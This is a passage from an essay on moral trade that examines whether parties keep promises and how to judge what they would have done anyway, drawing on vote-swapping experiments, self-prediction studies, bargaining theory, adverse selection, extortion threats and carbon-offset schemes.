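The best evidence on whether swappers keep their word comes from the 2016 US election. For *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping* (2018), the political scientist Alexander Coppock worked with TrumpTraders.org, which matched third-party supporters in swing states with supporters of the Democrat, Hillary Clinton, in safe states. Of 4,500 third-party supporters who signed up, 500 were randomly left unmatched, and to them it looked as if the site had failed to find a partner. In a post-election survey, 57 percent of those assigned to matching said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 25 percent of the unmatched group.

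If everyone in the first group had voted for their own favorite despite promising to vote for Clinton, the two groups would have voted alike. The difference between them suggests that at least some people changed their votes as promised, but it is much less certain how many did. Only 218 people answered the survey, and because both groups responded at about the same rate, only about 25 of them can have been from the unmatched group. People who broke their promise may also have been less willing to answer the survey or to admit what they had done. And Coppock surveyed only the swing-state voters, so the results don't show whether their partners in safe states kept their side of the deal.

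In the group assigned to matching, 37 percent reported a completed swap, compared with 15 percent of the unmatched group. This 22-point difference in swaps can't fully explain the 32-point increase in Clinton votes. Some people may have misremembered or found partners elsewhere. Taking part may also have changed votes without a completed swap, or the small sample may have distorted the figures.

Only 54 percent of respondents thought that people on such sites would swap as promised. Some did not fully trust their own partners but thought a swap was worth trying. This makes sense if they lose little by swapping. Suppose a swing-state voter thinks their partner has a one-half chance of voting as promised, and no chance of voting that way without the swap. The swap is worth making if the partner's vote is worth more than twice what the voter loses by giving up their own first choice. That loss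 is small for someone who already wants Clinton to win the state.

### Promises about the distant future

A vote swapper usually has to trust a stranger for a few days or weeks, but some proposed deals would last for decades. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people might make before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI greatly speeds up its own development and perhaps creates enormous wealth. In one example, Beth agrees to pay Bill if resources in space become available for private ownership by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they don't. An escrow service could hold money they already have, but not wealth they don't own yet. Forethought concludes that courts in common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, would probably not enforce a promise to pay such uncertain future income. Two rival powers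 that agreed to share future resources would have no higher court to turn to. They could set terms for 20 years at a time, but Forethought warns that each might then race to gain a stronger position before the agreement ran out.

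## Finding out what the other side would have done anyway

Even if Victoria watched every meal Paul ate for a year, she wouldn't learn what he would have eaten without the deal. He would eat the same meals whether he gave up meat because of the deal or was about to give it up anyway.

Ord thinks contract law can't help here, and deposits don't help either. Victoria could ask Paul to stake $5,000 on the statement that he would otherwise have gone on eating meat. But she couldn't tell whether the statement was true or false unless she found something like an old email in which he told a friend he was giving up meat. Honest people and liars would be about equally likely to lose the money, and by the earlier formula no deposit is then large enough.

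Researchers can estimate what a group would have done anyway by randomly leaving some people out of the trade. In the 2016 vote-swapping experiment, 25 percent of the small unmatched group said they had voted for Clinton, so perhaps a quarter of the matched voters would have done so without a swap. Even with a precise figure, a Clinton supporter in a safe state couldn't know whether their own partner belonged to that quarter.

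Victoria therefore has to start with what Paul tells her. He might be wrong about himself, or he might have a reason to hide the truth.

### How well people know their own defaults

Ord's point that long deals are harder to judge holds even if Paul is only slightly unsure what he would do without a deal. Suppose he thinks that in any year there is between a 5 and a 15 percent chance that he would give up meat for good. For a one-year deal, the two estimates are 10 percentage points apart. By the end of the fifth year, the chance that he would already have given it up is between 23 and 56 percent, a gap of 33 points.

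Ord adds that Paul would find it even harder to judge what he would have done without Victoria's offer if people knew he was interested in moral trade and many such trades concerned vegetarianism. Presumably, another vegetarian might then have made him an offer instead.

The deal can also change Paul. Ord borrows Aristotle's idea that people become virtuous by practicing virtuous acts, and suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a trade may become more compassionate. After three years, Paul might keep avoiding meat even if Victoria stopped donating. Her money would have been well spent, because the trade caused the change. But she would have no reason to renew the deal, because he would now avoid meat without it.

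Psychologists have tested how well people predict their own good behavior. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students at Cornell University whether they would do something generous and whether other students would. They compared these predictions with what students did when they faced the real choice. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) gives the main figures and a similar result for voting, and *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001) describes the experiment on donations.

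| Act | Students' prediction for themselves | Prediction for other students | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donate part of a $5 fee | about $2.50 | $1.80 | $1.53 |

The students overestimated their own generosity in every case but predicted each other's much more accurately. Only 13 students faced the real choice in the donation experiment, judging by the $19.89 that charities received and the average donation of $1.53. Epley and Dunning found part of the explanation in two further studies. People consider how often others do something when they predict a stranger's behavior, but they are unwilling to use the same figure to predict their own.

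This error can make a trade look worse or better than it is. People who think the promised act is good may exaggerate the chance that they would have done it anyway. Victoria sees some value in fighting poverty, so she might tell Paul there was a 50 percent chance that she would have raised her donations without him. Paul needs that chance to be below 45 percent for the trade to be worth making, so he would turn her down. If the true chance was only 25 percent, he would miss a gain of $80.

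The bias has the opposite effect when the good act is the one a person would give up. Christopher says he was going to give $1,000 to gun control. If he is like the students who planned to buy daffodils, he may be 83 percent sure of this when the real chance is 43 percent. If he didn't donate, he would spend the money on himself. On the earlier scale, Rebecca scores 8 if they both give to Oxfam. Without the deal, her gun rights donation is worth 10 points unless his donation cancels it. If she accepts his figure, she expects to score 1.7 without the deal, so the deal seems to gain her 6.3 points. At the real chance, she would expect to score 5.7 without the deal, so she gains only 2.3.

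People also underestimate how much their circumstances affect them. Dunning describes an experiment in which a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students predicted they would be about 90 percent likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected other students' rate of helping to fall from 72 percent alone to 50 percent in a group. The actual rate fell from 50 to 23 percent. Similarly, Paul might not expect a vegetarian roommate or a better office cafeteria to change his diet, although he would expect either to change someone else's.

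The pattern isn't universal. At a summer school in Mallorca, children from Britain and other individualist countries gave away many fewer candies than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave about as many as predicted.

People don't always exaggerate their virtue, either. *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024) summarizes two experiments by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad with about 3,200 people in Canada and the United States. One group predicted how much they would cheat on a math task if they had the chance. A separate group who did have the chance cheated much less than the first group had predicted for themselves. The difference disappeared when the researchers measured dishonesty with another task, so it would be hard to correct someone's account of what they would have done anyway by a standard amount.

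The largest study here, *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013), also found errors in both directions. It compared 29,403 interviews conducted before three elections with official records of who voted.

| Election | Said they would vote but didn't | Said they wouldn't vote but did |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 US presidential election | 13% | 55% |
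| 2009 New Jersey election | 54% | 29% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall elections | 17% | 40% |

The last column matters most to Victoria, because Paul is telling her what he would not have done. Some people may have said they wouldn't vote just to get off the phone, since that answer ended the interview in the 2008 surveys. Others may not have foreseen that campaigners or friends would persuade them to vote. Paul is probably more reliable than these nonvoters, because giving up meat for a year is much harder than voting once, but even if he is sincere, he could still be wrong about what he would have done.

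Victoria's guess about what he would have done anyway may be about as good as his own. Dunning reports that people who read five facts about a stranger's view of an election were about as accurate as the stranger at predicting whether the stranger would vote. The correlations with actual voting were 0.48 and 0.51. Roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last.

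But outsiders make mistakes too. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* describes two replications, each with about 800 people, in which participants overestimated how much self-interest affects other people's intentions. If Victoria assumes that Paul would never give up meat without getting something in return, she may overestimate how much the trade changes what he does.

### Reasons to misreport

Paul may know what he would have done and still prefer not to tell her. If he pretends to love steak, his sacrifice seems greater, so he can ask for a larger donation. If he also hides a growing sympathy for animals, his promise seems to change his behavior more than it does. His tastes and sympathies are private information, which one party knows and the other can't check.

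In *Developing Counterfactual Trust in Moral Trade*, Rowlett (2024) finds the same incentive among grant-makers. Each has a reason to understate how much it values the project they might fund together, so that the other pays more. In the earlier example, the animal team rates the $1 million JBS campaign at 92 percent of the value of its favorite project, so it gains $20,000 if it pays $900,000. If it claims 89 percent instead, the human team must pay at least $110,000, and the animal team gains at least $30,000.

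But if the animal team claims a rating of 85 percent, it is asking for at least $150,000 from a human team that values the campaign at $120,000. The teams then make no deal, although honest ratings would have allowed one. The animal team doesn't know the human team's rating, so it can't tell how much it can safely exaggerate. Rowlett suggests that teams refuse to trade on implausible ratings and fund their own favorites instead. They would lose some good deals at first, but their partners would have a reason to be more honest later.

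In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no method of bargaining can completely solve this problem. In their model, a seller has one object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range of values it could have for the other. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. Both are neutral about risk and value each extra dollar equally. Either can refuse to take part, and nobody else contributes money.

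Under these conditions, no procedure can lead self-interested bargainers to trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. A seller with a low cost is tempted to claim a high one, so an honest answer has to earn them about as much as the lie would. A buyer who values the object highly needs a similar reward for honesty. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that the gains from trading aren't large enough to cover both rewards.

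To see how large this loss is, suppose Victoria offers a stranger money to give up meat for a year. His cost and the value she places on it are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. They each write down a price, and they make a deal only if her price is at least as high as his. She then pays him the midpoint of the two prices.

If the stranger wrote down his true cost and Victoria wrote down her true value, they would make every worthwhile deal. But the stranger can get more by asking for more than his cost, and Victoria can save money by offering less than her value. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on alone. The stranger asks for two-thirds of his cost plus $250, and Victoria offers two-thirds of her value plus about $83.

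Suppose the seller's cost is $450 and the buyer's value is $600. He asks for $550 and she offers $483, so they don't trade, although any price between $450 and $600 would have suited both. With these strategies, they trade only if her value exceeds his cost by at least $250. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure would produce larger gains on average.

| | Chance of a deal | Average gain when they make a deal | Expected gain |
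|---|---|---|---|
| They make every worthwhile deal | 1/2 | $333 | $167 |
| They use the best possible procedure | 9/32 | $500 | $141 |

The best procedure secures about 84 percent of the possible gains ($141 out of $167). It misses the 44 percent of worthwhile deals with the smallest gains. An outsider could make every worthwhile deal possible by subsidizing the bargaining, but the subsidy would have to average at least $167, as much as the deals would gain.

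The result doesn't apply if both sides already know that a trade would be worthwhile. If every stranger's cost was below $400 and Victoria's value was always above $500, she could offer a fixed $450 and everyone would accept. A fixed price can also remove the problem when a deal isn't always worthwhile, if the aim is only to make the deals both sides would accept at that price. But *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) proved that the problem returns when people trade several units or several kinds of goods. That may matter for moral trades that combine several promises.

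### When the default changes what the act is worth

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, Victoria at least knows what a deal would be worth to her. She no longer knows this if she is unsure what the other person would have done without the deal. If a committed meat eater agrees to be vegetarian for a year, that year is worth the full amount to her, but it is worth nothing if the person was about to become vegetarian anyway.

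Used-car buyers have a similar problem, which *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses to explain how a market can fail. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so all cars sell at the same price. In one of the paper's examples, with dollar amounts added, the cars are worth from $0 to $2,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth $1,000 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000.

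A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw. At any price up to $2,000, buyers value the cars on offer at only three-quarters of the price, on average. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

Victoria can end up in the same position. Suppose that when someone who would certainly have eaten meat promises to go a year without it, the promise costs them $400 and is worth $600 to her. Someone with a one-half chance of becoming vegetarian anyway gives up half as much on average, so their promise costs them $200 and is worth $300 to her. The strangers she could pay all keep their promises, but their chances of becoming vegetarian anyway are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and she can't tell who has which chance.

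| Victoria's offer | Who accepts | Average chance they would have eaten meat | Average value to Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | People at least 75% likely to have been vegetarian anyway | 12.5% | $75 |
| $200 | People at least 50% likely to have been vegetarian anyway | 25% | $150 |
| $400 | Everyone | 50% | $300 |

She loses a quarter of her money whichever offer she makes. Economists call this adverse selection, where an offer most attracts the people who are worth least to the person making it. If she valued a year without meat at more than $800, she could afford to pay everyone $400 and accept that half the money would be wasted. Otherwise she should make no offer, and the committed meat eaters who would have been good partners lose out too. Akerlof counts such lost trades as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the money that cheated buyers lose.

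Car buyers do have some advantages over Victoria. They find out what they bought once they start driving it, and Akerlof points out that a merchant who can recognize good cars and guarantee them can make a profit. A guarantee that Paul would not have become vegetarian anyway would do little for Victoria, because no event could ever entitle her to a refund. Adverse selection is an even greater danger for a service that matches strangers, since the service may attract people who promise what they were going to do anyway.

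### Evidence about defaults

Victoria can still improve her estimate. Her best starting point is usually what Paul did before anyone suggested a trade. Rowlett gives the example of a donor who has supported the same charities for years and will probably continue.

Rogers and Aida's study supports this approach. In all three elections, people's voting records predicted turnout better than their stated intentions did. In 2008, among people who had voted in the previous two general elections but said they wouldn't vote in this one, 76 percent voted. Asking people about their record first didn't make their predictions more accurate. In Wisconsin, the researchers asked some people whether they had voted in a recent election before asking about the next one, and asked others in the opposite order. About 80 percent of each group predicted correctly. Victoria should therefore look at Paul's past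 behavior herself instead of relying on him to take it into account.

However, a record can't rule out a change of mind. Christopher might have given to gun control every year and lost interest last month. A person might also build a misleading record to get better terms later. Rowlett doubts that many people would, because they would have to spend years supporting projects they considered second best.

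Organizations can publish how they make decisions. If a grant-maker explains how it estimates the good done per dollar, a partner can work out which project it would have chosen without a trade. The partner has to believe that the grant-maker holds its values honestly and follows them consistently, but doesn't have to share them. Rowlett recommends partly committing to the method in advance while leaving room to correct mistakes. The commitment makes it harder to adjust the figures when a trade comes up, but the more room the grant-maker keeps, the less certain it is what it would have done without the trade. The method also requires judgments about uncertain facts, which a grant-maker can bias from the start.

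A shorter deal leaves less time for Paul to change his mind. Victoria must reconsider his default at each renewal, but she can also use what she has learned since the last one. She might suspend the deal for a month to see what he eats. But if Paul expects the deal to resume, he has a reason to eat more meat than usual that month.

An outside evaluator with no stake in the deal can estimate what the other side would have done anyway. Rowlett takes as a model California's carbon offset system, which gives credits for reducing greenhouse gas emissions. Evaluators estimate what emissions would have been without a project, measure the actual emissions and credit the difference. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, similarly examines whether donors who promise to match other people's gifts would have given the money anyway. Both calculations rely partly on an estimate that nobody can check directly.

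Even so, outsiders can notice things that a person's own statement leaves out. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers describes two studies of phone calls to people who said they would vote, most of whom didn't. In the first study, with 4,463 people, those whom callers rated as certain to vote were twice as likely to vote as those rated as unlikely to. The second found that callers were picking up nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. An evaluator might learn something about Paul by talking to him, although Paul would have more reason to prepare his answers than someone who gets an unexpected call about an election.

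Rowlett also suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as estimates of how likely those events are. The markets might be too small to be accurate, and grant-makers often reveal too little of their reasoning, but he thinks prediction markets could work for a large trade with public information.

A bet on what Paul will eat without a deal can be settled only if there is no deal. If the deal goes ahead, the organizers have to return the money, so people who expect a deal have little reason to investigate his habits. The price could also overstate the chance that Paul would give up meat anyway, because Victoria is most likely to back out if she hears that he is becoming a vegetarian, and so the bets would tend to be settled in those cases.

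One solution would be to cancel a random tenth of all deals and settle only the bets on those. This would lose about a tenth of the surplus, but evaluators could also use the canceled deals to test their estimates. As in the vote-swapping experiment, they would learn how accurate the estimates were on average, but not whether any particular estimate was right.

### Acts the other side already values

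As the Good Food Institute example suggested, when someone promises an act they already rate highly, it is harder to trust that they wouldn't have done it anyway. Rowlett turns this into a simple rule that compares the value that person places on the shared project with the value they place on their favorite project.

| Value of the shared project, compared with their favorite | How easily they can establish counterfactual trust |
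|---|---|
| 0–40% | Very easily |
| 41–80% | Relatively easily |
| 81–100% | With difficulty |

Rowlett calls the percentages in his post "somewhat arbitrary best guesses," but a rough calculation supports the general pattern. Suppose a team rates its favorite project at 100 points and a second project lower, and will fund whichever it rates higher when the time comes. Until then, new evidence changes each rating by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the second project starts at 40 points, it has almost no chance of overtaking the favorite. The chance is about 8 percent if it starts at 80 points, 29 percent at 92, and 36 percent at 95.

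On these assumptions, the human team should refuse the JBS deal, because 29 percent is above its limit of one in six. The Good Food Institute deal would still be worth making, because 36 percent is below each side's limit of 47 percent.

Victoria's beliefs about Paul's values matter as much as what he tells her. In one of Rowlett's examples, a team says it considers a project 40 percent as valuable as its favorite, but its partner thinks the true figure is 85 percent. The partner will want more evidence that the team is being honest about its rating and wouldn't have funded the project anyway.

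Two teams that each rate a project at 40 percent of its cost can trust that neither would fund it alone, but they can't make a deal because together they would pay only 80 percent. Rowlett thinks trades among a larger number of distinct worldviews may be more promising. If a third team with the same rating joins, they can pay up to 120 percent. No two of them could have funded the project without the third, so each has good reason to think the others would not have funded it anyway. However, the three teams have to check one another's ratings and agree on how to divide the bill.

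Rowlett also thinks teams within one organization can trade more easily, because they communicate often and can see how the others make decisions. The easiest case is a single donor who supports several causes and is effectively trading with themselves. They still have to guess what they would have done otherwise, but they have no reason to lie about it.

### What a donation to charity changes

Trades often involve donations, so the parties also need to know what the charity would have achieved without their money. Kaufman argues in *Counterfactual Trust* that when a charity claims to save a life for a certain amount, it is claiming that one more person will live if the donor gives that amount than if they give nothing. Charities have an incentive to quote the lowest figure they can, because low figures attract donations.

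A donor can check whether the charity spent the money on the program it advertised, but it is harder to know whether someone else would have paid for it. That depends on the charity's room for more funding, which is how much more money it can use well. If a program needs $1 million and other donors are about to provide it, another $1,000 may change very little. Kaufman thinks the incentives for charities are mild enough that good evaluators can mostly deal with this problem, as long as they track both room for more funding and how effective the programs are.

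Kaufman notices a particular risk with charities that people of very different views support. If a donation helps such a charity reach its limit sooner, other donors may give elsewhere, perhaps to causes the first donor opposes. Moral traders often choose this kind of charity. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher give $2,000 to Oxfam, and another donor responds by moving $1,000 from Oxfam to gun control. Oxfam and gun control each gain $1,000 overall, so Rebecca scores −6 instead of 8, the same as if Christopher had broken his promise.

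## Being paid to stop: inflated and manufactured defaults

Paul was already eating meat when he and Victoria made their deal. If such deals became common, other people might start eating meat, or claim to be about to, so that someone would pay them to stop. The payment would then be a perverse incentive, because it would encourage the conduct the buyer wants to reduce. Ord gives the example of a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage.

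Even an uncertain payment can give someone a reason to start doing what others would pay him to stop. Suppose a man slightly prefers vegetarian food, so a year of eating meat would cost him $50 in lost enjoyment, and vegetarians pay $400 to people who give up meat for a year. He gains on average by taking up meat if he has more than a one in eight chance of being paid to stop. If the chance is one in four and four such men take up meat, on average one gets paid to stop and the other three go on eating it, so there are three more meat eaters than if nobody had offered to pay.

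### A plan, a bluff or a threat

Kaufman's *Counterfactual Trust* describes two neighbors who live by the ocean. One talks of adding a second story to his house, which would block the other's view, and offers not to build it if she pays him. Kaufman calls this extortion, and thinks extortion accounts for nearly all the ordinary trades in which counterfactual trust is a serious problem. Yet if the man really wants the extra floor, and it is worth less to him than the view is to her, both are better off if she pays. Kaufman suspects that we prohibit such deals anyway because the woman can't tell whether the man wants to build or only wants the money.

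Suppose a man asks his neighbor to pay him $15,000 not to add a floor that would block her view, and the view is worth $20,000 to her. He may really plan to build, with the floor worth $10,000 to him after building costs. He may be bluffing, in which case the floor would cost him $3,000 more than it is worth to him and he would drop the idea if she refused. Or he may be making a threat that he will carry out. The floor would still lose him $3,000, but he has paid a builder a $5,000 deposit that he loses if he cancels, so he builds if she refuses.

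| His position | If she refuses | Her gain from paying, compared with refusing | Her gain from paying, compared with him never expecting money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real plan | He builds | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Bluff | He doesn't build | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Threat | He builds | $5,000 | −$15,000 |

A man asks his neighbor to pay him not to add a floor that would block her view. He may want the floor, be bluffing, or intend to build it only if she refuses to pay. She would see much the same thing in each case, since he can show her an architect's drawings whether or not he means to use them. If she pays, he doesn't build, and she doesn't learn what he would have done. If she refuses and he doesn't build, he was probably bluffing, but she had to risk the view to find out. If he does build, she still can't tell whether he wanted the floor or was carrying out a threat. Even a signed contract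 with a builder doesn't show that he wanted it, since he may have signed it to convince her. Her best evidence is what he did before he knew she might pay, such as applying for a permit years before she moved in.

The threat also shows that "what he would do without a trade" can mean either what he would do if she turned him down today or what he would have done if he had never expected anyone to pay. She may be right that he will build if she refuses, and still be $15,000 worse off than if he had never thought of asking for money. Similarly, if Victoria secretly watched the man who started eating meat so that someone would pay him to stop, she would see him eating it. But he would have stayed vegetarian if he had expected everyone to refuse, so a reputation for refusing could protect her.

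People can also exaggerate how strongly they feel, as Paul might by pretending to love steak. Pelc points out that political opponents who agree to redirect their donations have a similar incentive. But in the second survey, respondents were no more willing to trade with a "strongly committed" opponent than with a moderate one. Pelc suggests that respondents may be reluctant to deal with committed opponents. If so, exaggerating would gain people little, although respondents might react differently with real money at stake.

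### Would people stop making harmful offers?

Ord accepts that perverse incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts they would make things worse overall. He argues that if people strongly believed that offers of a certain kind did more harm than good, they "would simply stop making such offers."

This works well in a simple case. Suppose each offer persuades one person to give up meat for a year but leads an average of 1.5 others to start eating it for a year. Victoria cares about all animals, including those the new meat eaters eat. If she knows these figures, she can see that her offer costs her $400 and adds half a year of meat eating, so she stops making it. A factory owner whose smoke harms only other people has no such reason to stop.

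It works less well when the encouragement comes from the market as a whole. Suppose 20 vegetarians each pay one person to give up meat. Once there are ten or more offers a year, people hear about them, and 30 take up meat in the hope of being paid, so there are ten more meat eaters overall. But if Victoria alone withdraws, 19 people stop and 30 still start, so there are 11 more. Her offer does $800 of good by her values and costs her $400, so she has a reason to keep making it. All 20 would be better off if nobody made offers, but they would have to agree to stop together.

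People may also care about only some of the consequences. The woman by the ocean gains $5,000 by paying a neighbor who would otherwise build. Other homeowners may hear about the payment and draw up plans that would block other people's views. If she cares only about her own view, those people's losses give her no reason not to pay.

Ord's reply also depends on people noticing the harm. Someone who started eating meat in the hope of being paid looks like any other meat eater, so buyers could keep making harmful offers for years without realizing it.

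### Threats and the gains from compromise

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill think that trade and compromise between large groups with different values are the most likely route to a future close to the best one possible, but that threats could destroy most of the gains (*Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought, 2025).

In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. In a trade, by contrast, both people can agree that their commitments made the world no worse.

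Some threats would fail, and the people who made them might then carry them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a few such cases could cancel much of the good in the world if bad outcomes matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose resources used to carry out threats do 19 times as much harm as the same resources would do good if used well. If people spent 5 percent of all resources on carrying out threats, they would cancel the good done by the other 95 percent. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people unwilling to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who were willing.

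Better enforcement could make this problem worse, because it can make threats as well as promises believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts almost unbreakable, which would largely solve the problem of factual trust. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, warns that groups could also bind themselves to produce things that others consider bad unless those others pay.

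Forethought's essay recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but is uncertain whether all sides would accept a legal system that could prevent them. It acknowledges that it isn't based on close study of the question. Few people publish on threats, partly because doing so can make readers more likely to use them. The essay therefore shows how much threats could destroy but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

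### Paying to keep forests standing

Payments to protect the environment provide better evidence about inflated defaults, because researchers have estimated what would have happened without the payments. Offset schemes are also the model for the proposal to have outside evaluators judge the defaults in moral trades.

Pelc treats Norway's payments to Brazil through the Amazon Fund to protect the rainforest as a moral trade. Brazil gives more weight to economic development because it is poorer. Pelc expects such trades to remain worthwhile until both countries put the same relative value on protecting more forest. In an early deal of this type, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed.

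Norway has since pledged $3 billion to a new Brazilian fund, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility. In *Norway's USD 3b pledge* (Usher, 2025), the economist Bård Harstad said that Norway had underestimated the weaknesses in the fund's design and should have required Brazil to improve it.

A payment can change what forest owners do. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) tested this in 121 villages in western Uganda, using public lotteries to choose 60 where owners could sign up for payments. Owners who cleared no trees received 70,000 Ugandan shillings ($28) per hectare each year for two years, and monitors made spot checks. Satellite images taken about a year and a half into the program showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2 percent in the 60 villages and by 9.1 percent in the others. The study found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land.

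Only 32 percent of owners signed up. The researchers calculated that if these had been the owners who were going to cut down the fewest trees anyway, the program would have saved no forest, even if everyone who was paid kept their promise. To check whether they were, the researchers used data from the other villages to predict how much each owner would have cleared without the program. Owners who were likely to clear little were no more likely to sign up than the others. One reason may be that most of those who stayed out had never heard of the program or didn't know what it was. A better-known program might attract more people who never meant to clear their land.

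The payment rule also gave owners little reason to exaggerate how much they planned to clear, because they earned the same amount for each hectare they left standing, whatever they would otherwise have done with it. The program therefore paid some people for trees they would have kept. Even so, Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that the benefit of delaying carbon emissions was 2.4 times the program's cost, assuming that owners would take four years to catch up on the clearing they had put off. If owners caught up as soon as the payments ended, the benefit would be only 0.8 times the cost.

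Forest projects that sell carbon credits usually earn them for the difference between predicted and actual deforestation, so a higher prediction means more credits to sell. Each credit represents a metric ton of carbon dioxide.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) checked these predictions for 27 projects in six tropical countries. It compared forest loss at each site after the project began with loss in a weighted mix of other areas where forest had previously disappeared at about the same rate. Of the 26 sites with a close enough match, only six showed some evidence that the project had reduced deforestation. In Peru, where results were best, the projects had predicted an average loss of 3,661 hectares a year. The estimated reduction was 686 or 1,269 hectares, depending on the comparison areas.

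For 18 of the projects, the researchers could also estimate how many credits corresponded to extra reductions in emissions. Developers had expected to earn up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only about 5.5 million of these (6 percent) were backed by such reductions. By November 2021, the projects had issued 62 million credits, and buyers had used at least 14.6 million to offset their own emissions.

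*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) disputes these results. It uses different figures for the projects' predictions and for the credits they earned per hectare, and it compares the real reductions with the credits the projects issued rather than the credits they expected. The last change alone makes only a modest difference, since 5.5 million is still about 9 percent of 62 million. The disagreement over the predictions could matter more.

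West and colleagues also cite a study of similar projects in which forest disappeared half as fast as on matched land (0.2 percent a year compared with 0.4 percent). Many projects may therefore do some good, though much less than they claim.

A developer can make a high prediction without lying. West and colleagues suggest that some developers relied on alarming trends that no longer applied. Projects also tended to keep the same prediction for ten years, even if conditions changed. Other developers may have inflated their predictions to sell more credits, but a buyer can't tell from the number alone which of these happened.

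### Making waste in order to destroy it

Forest developers could overstate the danger to the trees, but some factories could produce more of the pollution that buyers paid them to destroy. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, typically in amounts equal to 1.5 to 4 percent of the refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, they could earn carbon credits by destroying this gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying it cost them less than €1 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

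The treaty's scheme for developing countries was called the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that factories in the scheme produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it.

A similar pattern appeared in Russia under another of the treaty's schemes, Joint Implementation. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes three projects at two sites that made HCFC-22 and sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. Two of the projects began with safeguards against producing extra waste. In June 2011, they dropped these safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste from making both gases immediately rose to unprecedented levels. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per ton of product, not from making more product.

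Destroying a ton of SF6 earned 23,900 credits. At the mid-2011 price of more than €10 per credit, each extra ton was worth more than €239,000. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that at one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of the useful output to 16.9 percent. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that 28 to 33 million credits were undeserved, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued for periods without safeguards. Kollmuss told The Daily Star, in *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, that the researchers couldn't prove fraud and could only point to the timing.

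Checking that the factories destroyed the gas would not have exposed the problem, because much of the gas would never have existed without the payments. Outside auditors didn't prevent it either. According to the original project documents, the plants had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the scheme, but according to the revised documents they hadn't, and a different auditing firm confirmed each account. The auditors also failed to flag reports in which a plant had supposedly destroyed more HFC-23 than it produced.

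These schemes offer a partial test of Ord's reply. The European Union eventually banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market, after the problem was widely publicized. But the Russian projects dropped their safeguards at about the same time, when the danger was already well known. An inflated credit also allowed its buyer to emit another ton of carbon dioxide, just as a valid one did, so most of the harm fell on other people.

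Under the treaty, a selling country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued under Joint Implementation. This was supposed to make the country cut emissions elsewhere if the credit was false. But about 95 percent of the credits came from countries with far more allowances than they needed, so they could cancel some without cutting emissions. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent additional reductions, and that their use may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tons.

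### How far this applies to Victoria and Paul

Victoria has a better reason to check than the buyer of a carbon credit, because she wants fewer animals to suffer and a false reduction is worth nothing to her. Paul also has less room to inflate his default than a chemical plant does. He can only eat so much meat, and eating more wouldn't earn him anything if Victoria paid a fixed amount for the year. If she paid for each steak he gave up, he would have a reason to start ordering steak every night.

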